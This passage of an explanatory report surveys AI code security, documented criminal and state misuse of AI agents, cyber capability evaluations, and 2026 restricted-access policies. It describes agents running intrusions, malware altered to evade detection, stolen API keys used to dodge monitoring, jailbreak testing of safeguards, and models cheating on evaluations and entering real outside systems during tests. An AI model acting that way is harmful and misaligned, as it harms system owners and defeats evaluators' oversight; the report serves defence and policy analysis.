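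The wording of instructions can also do harm. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's existing style, a normal request, the gap grew on average and ranged from 39 to 55 points across the five models. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap. But in the backend tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, which suggests that the agents relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the good parts.

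More specific instructions bring larger gains if they fit the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method called BRACE, in which a model first identifies the weaknesses a task is likely to introduce, then writes the code with those in mind. In one comparison on Python tasks, 90.8% of the code written this way was safe, compared with 40.1% when the guidance covered randomly chosen weaknesses.

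Security guidance can make programs less likely to work, which is easy to miss if a study reports only the security of working code. In one run in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, detailed requirements raised the secure share of working applications from 65% to 86%. But the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

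**Scanning.** Static analysis can give a model specific flaws to fix. Fu and colleagues passed analysers' warnings about Copilot's code to Copilot Chat, which fixed up to 55.5% of the problems. This helps only with flaws that the analyser reports, and Vero and colleagues cite studies in which such tools missed entire classes of flaws. Veracode maintains that a mid-priced model combined with its scanner is a better choice than the best model without one. This may well be true, but Veracode has an obvious commercial interest in saying so.

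**Automated review.** If agents fixed every flaw they could name when asked, the number of insecure answers in the C and C++ experiment would fall by about 70%. Sun and colleagues recommend such a review step but did not test whether the agents' fixes worked. The audit by Deng and colleagues is better evidence of what AI reviewers can do. Their system found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application. On the 200 real applications, it produced 11,150 initial reports, many of them duplicates. The researchers, with help from AI agents, merged these into 2,125 possible flaws. A second agent tried to confirm each one and reduced the number to 1,287, of which the two human reviewers accepted 92%. The audit took 128 hours of computing time.

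**Training.** In 2023 He and Vechev trained a small add-on for Salesforce's open model CodeGen, using pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. In their tests, the share of secure code rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the model remained about as good at writing working programs. The model had only 2.7 billion parameters, and the tests used short programs, many from the 2021 Copilot study. Sun and colleagues suggest having agents practice extensively in projects that already contain vulnerabilities, so that they learn when not to imitate the surrounding code.

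## Malicious use and attack capability, 2022 to 2026

An agent that can find and repair a flaw can also help someone exploit it. In 2021 OpenAI concluded that Codex gave attackers little help, but Chen and colleagues expected more capable models to excel at finding vulnerabilities and to lead to advances in malware. Both forecasts came true after several years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. By 2026 criminals and spies were using agents for most stages of an attack, and the newest models could take over a simulated company network on their own.

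### Documented misuse

Much of the public evidence comes from developers, who can see what people do with models that run on their servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises four of them.

| Who | What the model did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard | Most of the work, from preparing attacks to sorting stolen data | Adjusted the automated workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
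| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Explored victims' systems and extracted data | Set general goals and demanded payment | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown vulnerabilities around the clock and wrote exploits | Developed the tools and took part in break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted |
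| A French-speaking political activist, working alone | Examined targets and helped develop an exploit | Chose the targets and directed the agents | About 140,000 records stolen from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions |

These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. It warned that the published cases are not typical, because it chose the newest and most notable ones.

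AI helped some of these people mainly by saving time. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive security. In one month, one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, and parts of the operation kept running while its owners were away.

The ShinyHunters affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered, so they left the details to the AI model. In one case, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

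CyberScoop summarised the findings as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. The cases don't quite prove this, because Anthropic could not observe how the same people would have done without Claude, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. The cases are better evidence that a few people can now run a campaign that used to need a large team.

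A broader study by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards flagged some of the accounts, and company investigators found others. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. However, the study included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). People who make tools may leave more evidence than people who ask a few questions, so the share among all accounts banned for cyber activity could be lower.

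Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers are now distinguished from low-risk ones by "orchestration", meaning how well they get agents to carry out a whole operation, rather than by technical skill. OpenAI examined a different danger in 2021, when it asked whether Codex could write a piece of malware.

The Russian-speaking group used AI to make malware that keeps changing its form, which OpenAI had thought a stronger model might make possible. The group's agents monitored whether security products recognised the malware and altered it until the products no longer did. Chen and colleagues had thought that rate limits and monitoring could manage this risk in the near term. Anthropic eventually detected and stopped the group, but only after the group had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

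Stolen accounts make monitoring harder. The French-speaking activist spent a month using only API keys (the codes that give software access to a paid account) stolen from other customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but every attempt failed.

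#### How far outsiders agree

Most of these details come from Anthropic alone, since only the company can see the conversations. However, Microsoft had described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods in July 2026, and Anthropic published technical traces that other security teams can look for.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees that attackers are using AI more but gives a less dramatic account of what AI adds. On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also said that the attacks involved no new weaknesses and that the tools gave the attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

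The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic selected unusual cases while the NCSC was describing incidents across many sectors. The difference matters for defence because an organisation can prevent many of the attacks the NCSC describes by installing updates and protecting its passwords, but no update exists for a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

The NCSC attributed the low cost partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access. Developers can't monitor how people use downloaded models, so their threat reports miss a large part of malicious use.

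### What the tests measure

Threat reports describe only the malicious activity that someone detected. Testers measure what a model could do by giving it a target to attack and counting how often it succeeds.

A *capture-the-flag exercise* tests particular skills in isolation by having the model find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A *vulnerability-reproduction benchmark* tests whether the model can exploit known flaws in real software, but descriptions of those flaws may have been in its training data. A *simulated network*, often called a cyber range, requires the model to combine many steps across several computers. It is the closest of these tests to a real attack, though it usually has no staff watching for intruders and little of the clutter of a network in daily use.

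OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for all three. On the exercises, the model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI did not tell the model what the flaws were or show it the applications' source code, so it had to find a flaw as well as exploit it.

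The clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) and its predecessor passed 53%. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once (pass@k with *k* = 16). A model that succeeds on only 5% of its tries therefore has a 56% chance of passing a given scenario. This method is suitable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but an intruder in a monitored network may not get 16 tries, because a failed one can alert the defenders.

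Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reported in *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on network security tasks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on avoiding detection. But the model completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios. It often found a promising way in, then lost track of the plan or failed to adapt when an assumption was wrong.

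Irregular concluded that the model would especially help moderately skilled people, and would help experts with narrow, well-defined tasks. It said the scores measured "assisted reasoning capability, not real-world attack effectiveness".

OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get this rating. A "High" model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could no longer rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three kinds of test.

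### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. It succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher one would probably have produced more successes.

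Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so this failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good on The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on that network as the original Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model at that level.

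AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The test networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

Shorter tasks showed the same trend. AISI estimates models' time horizons for security tasks, as METR does for software, but at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI put the doubling time of this horizon at 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months. This revision raised the implied annual growth from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or a lasting change.

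### The autumn 2026 models

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the rating above "High". According to OpenAI, a model with this rating can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. The model scored 39.0% when OpenAI ran that version. Memorised answers may explain part of the gap, but the newer flaws may also have been harder. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, the model scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with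 hacking risks in check*.

A model that scores low on recent flaws can still have a serious attack capability, because an attacker may need only one vulnerability. During the same tests, GPT-6 Astra discovered two unreported vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit.

Irregular tested the model on current software and devices in which nobody had planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model:

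| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real systems, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| Real systems, "easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, "medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, "hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, "elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are not very reliable. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones. The overall improvement and the results on multi-stage scenarios are more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of these scenarios in its evaluation, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten at least once.

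By contrast, the score for avoiding detection has hardly changed since GPT-5.3-Codex got 53%. The scores may not come from identical tasks, but they suggest that models have improved much more at breaking into systems than at doing so unnoticed. This matters because in many tests no one is watching for intrusions.

Irregular used GPT-6 Astra to find previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and a mobile device. It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI, however, reported working exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. Both reports may be right, because testers have no shared definition of "hardened". In Irregular's browser test, for instance, one of the browser's main protections was off, so the exploit would not have been enough to take over an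 ordinary installation.

#### The hardened network

In spring AISI could not say how models would do against better defences, so it built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

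GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of AISI's hardened cyber range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The typical run took longer than the five hours in that title. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also devised new methods and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

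Zorz lists several reasons why the result may not carry over to a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions might have refused.
- The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- One of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
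- The network was small and did not use cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

The lack of a response is probably the most important. A security team would have had most of a day to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and models have made little progress at avoiding detection. But many organisations have no such team, and old software and forgotten accounts on a real network can make an attack easier. AISI also pointed out that a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

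Cheating is another problem for these measurements. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI had seen GPT-5.3-Codex take unintended shortcuts in two scenarios, and fixed the weaknesses in the tests that allowed them. Although real attackers also take shortcuts, they make a score less useful as a measure of the intended skill.

There is also direct evidence that success can carry over to systems with basic weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests in summer 2026, with no malicious user involved.

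### Finding and fixing flaws

Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update.

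Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. However, the figures do not separate the flaws that AI found from the rest, or show how serious each flaw was. A thousand fixes is good evidence of much faster repair work, but not of how much safer the software has become.

AISI tried using AI to defend its own systems. In two weeks, its staff used several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of their research platform and fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that could have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI gives no comparison with what the same staff would have found without AI, but the example shows that a defender can benefit without developing any exploits.

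OpenAI and Irregular have reported the new software flaws found during their GPT-6 Astra tests to the organisations responsible for the software. OpenAI also offers its security agent, Aardvark, free to some open-source projects, whose maintainers may have no budget for a professional audit.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders may have an advantage because they can examine their own code before release, and a single fix can protect everyone who uses the code. They can also get early access to the strongest models. If they find most of the serious flaws before attackers get similar models, fewer will be left to exploit.

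Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers would gain more because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. For example, an attacker can let an agent try something risky on a hospital's network and move on if it fails. The hospital can't let its own agent disconnect a computer whenever something looks suspicious, because a nurse may be using it to check a patient's medication.

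A fix also protects only the people who install it. Software companies may repair a flaw in a day, but a small business might not update its computers for months, and factories often run equipment that is hard to update. Finding flaws faster then adds to a list of repairs that is already too long. Horne similarly said the danger came from vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long".

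The record of attacks does not show whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In September, and again on 3 November, Martin reported that fixes had reached record numbers without a comparable rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. This weakens the case that AI favours defenders, but the agency gave no figures, and attackers could be using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want.

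In July AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, anyone could download a model with similar abilities in the first half of 2027. AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. But people can remove the safeguards from a model once they can download it, so defenders can't count on having more than a few months to fix the vulnerabilities that the strongest models find.

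## Restricted access returns in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to give defenders those few months by limiting who could use their strongest models. From June the US government imposed limits of its own, and both companies objected to them.

### OpenAI's precaution in February

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A "High" model can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target, or find and exploit important flaws automatically. OpenAI studied past attacks of both kinds that had caused severe harm and found that all of them had required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice.

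Each of OpenAI's three kinds of test measured one of these skills. GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for a "High" rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, which was necessary for the rating but not sufficient, so OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

On the same day, OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people keep using the model for risky security work if they prove who they are. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer repairing a system or from somebody planning to attack it, so OpenAI added the identity check.

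At first, logged-in users could use the model's security abilities by default, and only those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI expected other developers, including those of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to have them first. It also promised $10 million in free API use for defensive work.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

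Two months later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the company did not plan to make generally available. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

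Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so it gave the model first to organisations that could repair widely used software. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

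The company also said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before everyone could use a model this capable. It planned to try them first on a less risky model. It did not specify how well the safeguards had to work.

Willison, who had criticised OpenAI for shutting down Codex at short notice, found the security risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". There was good reason to start with the people who maintain Windows and Linux, because a fix to either protects everyone who installs it. But others could fairly complain that the arrangement favoured some of the world's richest companies. Mythos Preview was also better than any other model at ordinary programming, so the partners gained experience with a tool their competitors could not buy. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might run such projects in the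 medium term.

Announcing a model that is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, an objection OpenAI had faced over GPT-2, and Anthropic may well have welcomed the attention. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling. But the danger was real, and this time outsiders could check much of the evidence. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed the flaws that Anthropic described, and AISI's tests also showed a clear advance over earlier models.

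### OpenAI's models for verified defenders

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI began expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could look for flaws in compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave the model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It also gave government testers in the US and UK access to evaluate it.

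OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the decisions over time. This would be fairer than the Codex beta, in which applicants had to convince the company that they were promising testers. But an identity check doesn't show what somebody intends to do. The student in Anthropic's threat report who broke into organisations while applying for security jobs might have passed one easily.

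On 7 May OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The limited release therefore mainly controlled who could get help that GPT-5.5 would refuse.

Restricted access also fails if approved users lose control of their accounts. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems protected against phishing. The rule makes it harder to steal a password, but does not stop an approved user from passing on what the model produces. It also would not help if somebody stole the model's weights, because the thief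 could run a copy without an account.

### One model with two names

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two versions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for everyone and Mythos 5 as the version with some safeguards removed, initially for Glasswing partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, as *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes.

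Fable 5 used classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. They also flagged apparent attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic included distillation because the competitor's model might reach the public without the safeguards.

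Anthropic considered these protections good enough for general release. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of using the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic admitted that it probably could not prevent such methods entirely, but hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect attackers before they did much harm.

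This condition was weaker than the April announcement might have suggested. Anthropic had made the dangerous abilities harder to reach, but not impossible for every attacker to reach, and it decided for itself when the barrier was high enough.

### The export-control order

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, but its other models stayed available. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department had relied on export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries.

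The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over such narrow weaknesses, nearly all new releases would stop.

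Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders assess its own case. AISI's early progress gave officials some reason to doubt the safeguards, though it does not show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models that stayed on sale.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The department could instead have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items, but in 2025 the Trump administration had cancelled the rule that would have put model weights on that list.

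Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. It calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds and came only after customers had begun to depend on the model. The administration's already poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

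The government later lifted the controls, and the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. The original order would have excluded a hospital security team in Manchester, however carefully it had proved its identity, even if it protected the same kinds of patient records as a team in Chicago.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

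OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. It had not planned to, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. On 26 June the company confirmed that only a few organisations vetted by the government would get the model at first. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The company went along with it because it thought this was the best way to reach wider access.

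In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was starting to dictate who could use future models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If officials can deny that a decision exists, a company or rejected user has little chance of challenging it.

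An executive order issued in June had seemed to rule out such restrictions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause that authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models. The order asked only for voluntary cooperation, including a framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced models. Just Security explains that a mandatory system would have needed a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. PYMNTS reported that the administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic before it had carried out the order. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

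Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, found that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

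The last of these uncertainties affects safety directly, because Britain's AISI has provided much of the independent evidence about the strongest models. Foreign testing has not stopped, since AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. But if the framework delays foreign institutes' access until after a model's release, they may find problems too late to prevent them.

There is a good case for government involvement in principle. Until June, two companies decided which banks, hospitals and software projects got the best protection, and voters could not remove the people who made those decisions. Governments may also know about threats that a company does not. According to the NYU analysis, one benefit of the June order is that it started work on a government benchmark that could establish when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic itself wants the government to have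 the power to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. A secret framework, however, has none of the features that would make government control better than company control.

### The autumn releases

In September Anthropic again split access, making Fable 5.1 available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 available to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three tiers of access. Glasswing members moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

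Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, again sharing one underlying model. Organisations that protect computer systems or do life sciences research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes. Its price starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. The lower price helps smaller organisations that Anthropic has approved.

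The programme also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, although they belong to less capable classes of model. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. By November, a less restricted class of model therefore had abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners in September. If the company had restricted only its Mythos models, users could have avoided the restrictions by using Opus 5.5.

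### Tiered access from the user's side

Most users don't need to apply for access. A person who wants help from GPT-5.3-Codex with a recipe website signs in and gets the full model. If the person starts looking for flaws in software, automated monitors examine the requests, the commands the model runs and its answers.

OpenAI divides security work into three categories. The model gives ordinary help with low-risk work, such as a student's exercise. High-risk work, such as having an agent look for unknown vulnerabilities, may be legitimate but could also help someone prepare an attack, so the model gives a limited answer or the user may need verification. OpenAI prohibits the third category, harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords. It also records strikes against accounts, and experts review the more serious cases.

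A flagged user may get an answer from GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that users can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity on a website, and that a company can request access for a whole team. At launch, users saw a notice of the switch to GPT-5.2 only in a test version of Codex CLI, though OpenAI promised to add the notice elsewhere. Without it, a programmer might not know why the model had suddenly become worse.

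By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5:

| Level | For whom | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialists who pass stricter checks | Authorised tests that break into systems to find weaknesses |

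Users remain monitored after verification and can lose access. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access still blocks requests to steal passwords or attack someone else's system.

#### What it costs legitimate users

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of the people affected are probably honest, because attackers are rare. Suppose that a million sessions include 100 by attackers, and the classifiers catch all 100. If they flag 4% of all sessions, they flag 40,000, of which 39,900 (99.75%) belong to people who mean no harm.

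Individual users' experiences can also differ widely from the average. Someone writing a wedding speech will hardly ever see the fallback, while a security professional may see it all day. At launch, Fable 5 also sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model because Anthropic preferred broad safeguards to a later release. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepts that Anthropic is being consistent.

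Outside the sensitive subjects, the loss seems small. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Since they are the same model, Anthropic attributes the difference of 0.7 percentage points to tasks where the safeguards intervened. However, this is one benchmark, and it does not measure how much time a biologist loses when the model declines a question essential to their work.

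Some users also give up privacy. Anthropic keeps all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the models' responses, for 30 days to look for attacks visible only across many conversations. It logs any human access to the data, does not use it for training, and deletes nearly all of it after the 30 days. This is still a problem for a law firm that has promised clients not to let outsiders store their documents. Anthropic is developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some approved security customers may keep their existing arrangements, under which their data is not retained.

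People without an employer or a public record may find it harder to show that their work is legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges that Trusted Access may not suit everyone, and plans to rely more on checks of individual requests than of whole accounts. That would reduce the harm from a mistaken flag, but it would also bring back the original problem that a defender and an attacker can make the same request.

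### How 2026 differs from 2021

The restrictions of 2026 resemble the Codex beta because in both periods the developer kept the model on its own servers and chose who could use it. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Codex beta, 2021 to 2023 | Restrictions of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was known of the danger | Little help for attackers; insecure suggestions were the larger concern | Thousands of serious flaws found, and successful attacks on simulated networks |
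| Who was admitted | Applicants who seemed likely to be good testers | Maintainers of critical software and verified security professionals |
| What was withheld | Open-ended use through the API | At first a whole model, later mostly security and biology abilities |
| What would end the restriction | No stated condition | Better safeguards for Anthropic, better verification for OpenAI |

The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026 than in 2021, when OpenAI had to justify its waiting list largely by what it did not know. The restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex were still a precaution, but by April 2026 Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs, and a government institute had independently tested Anthropic's model.

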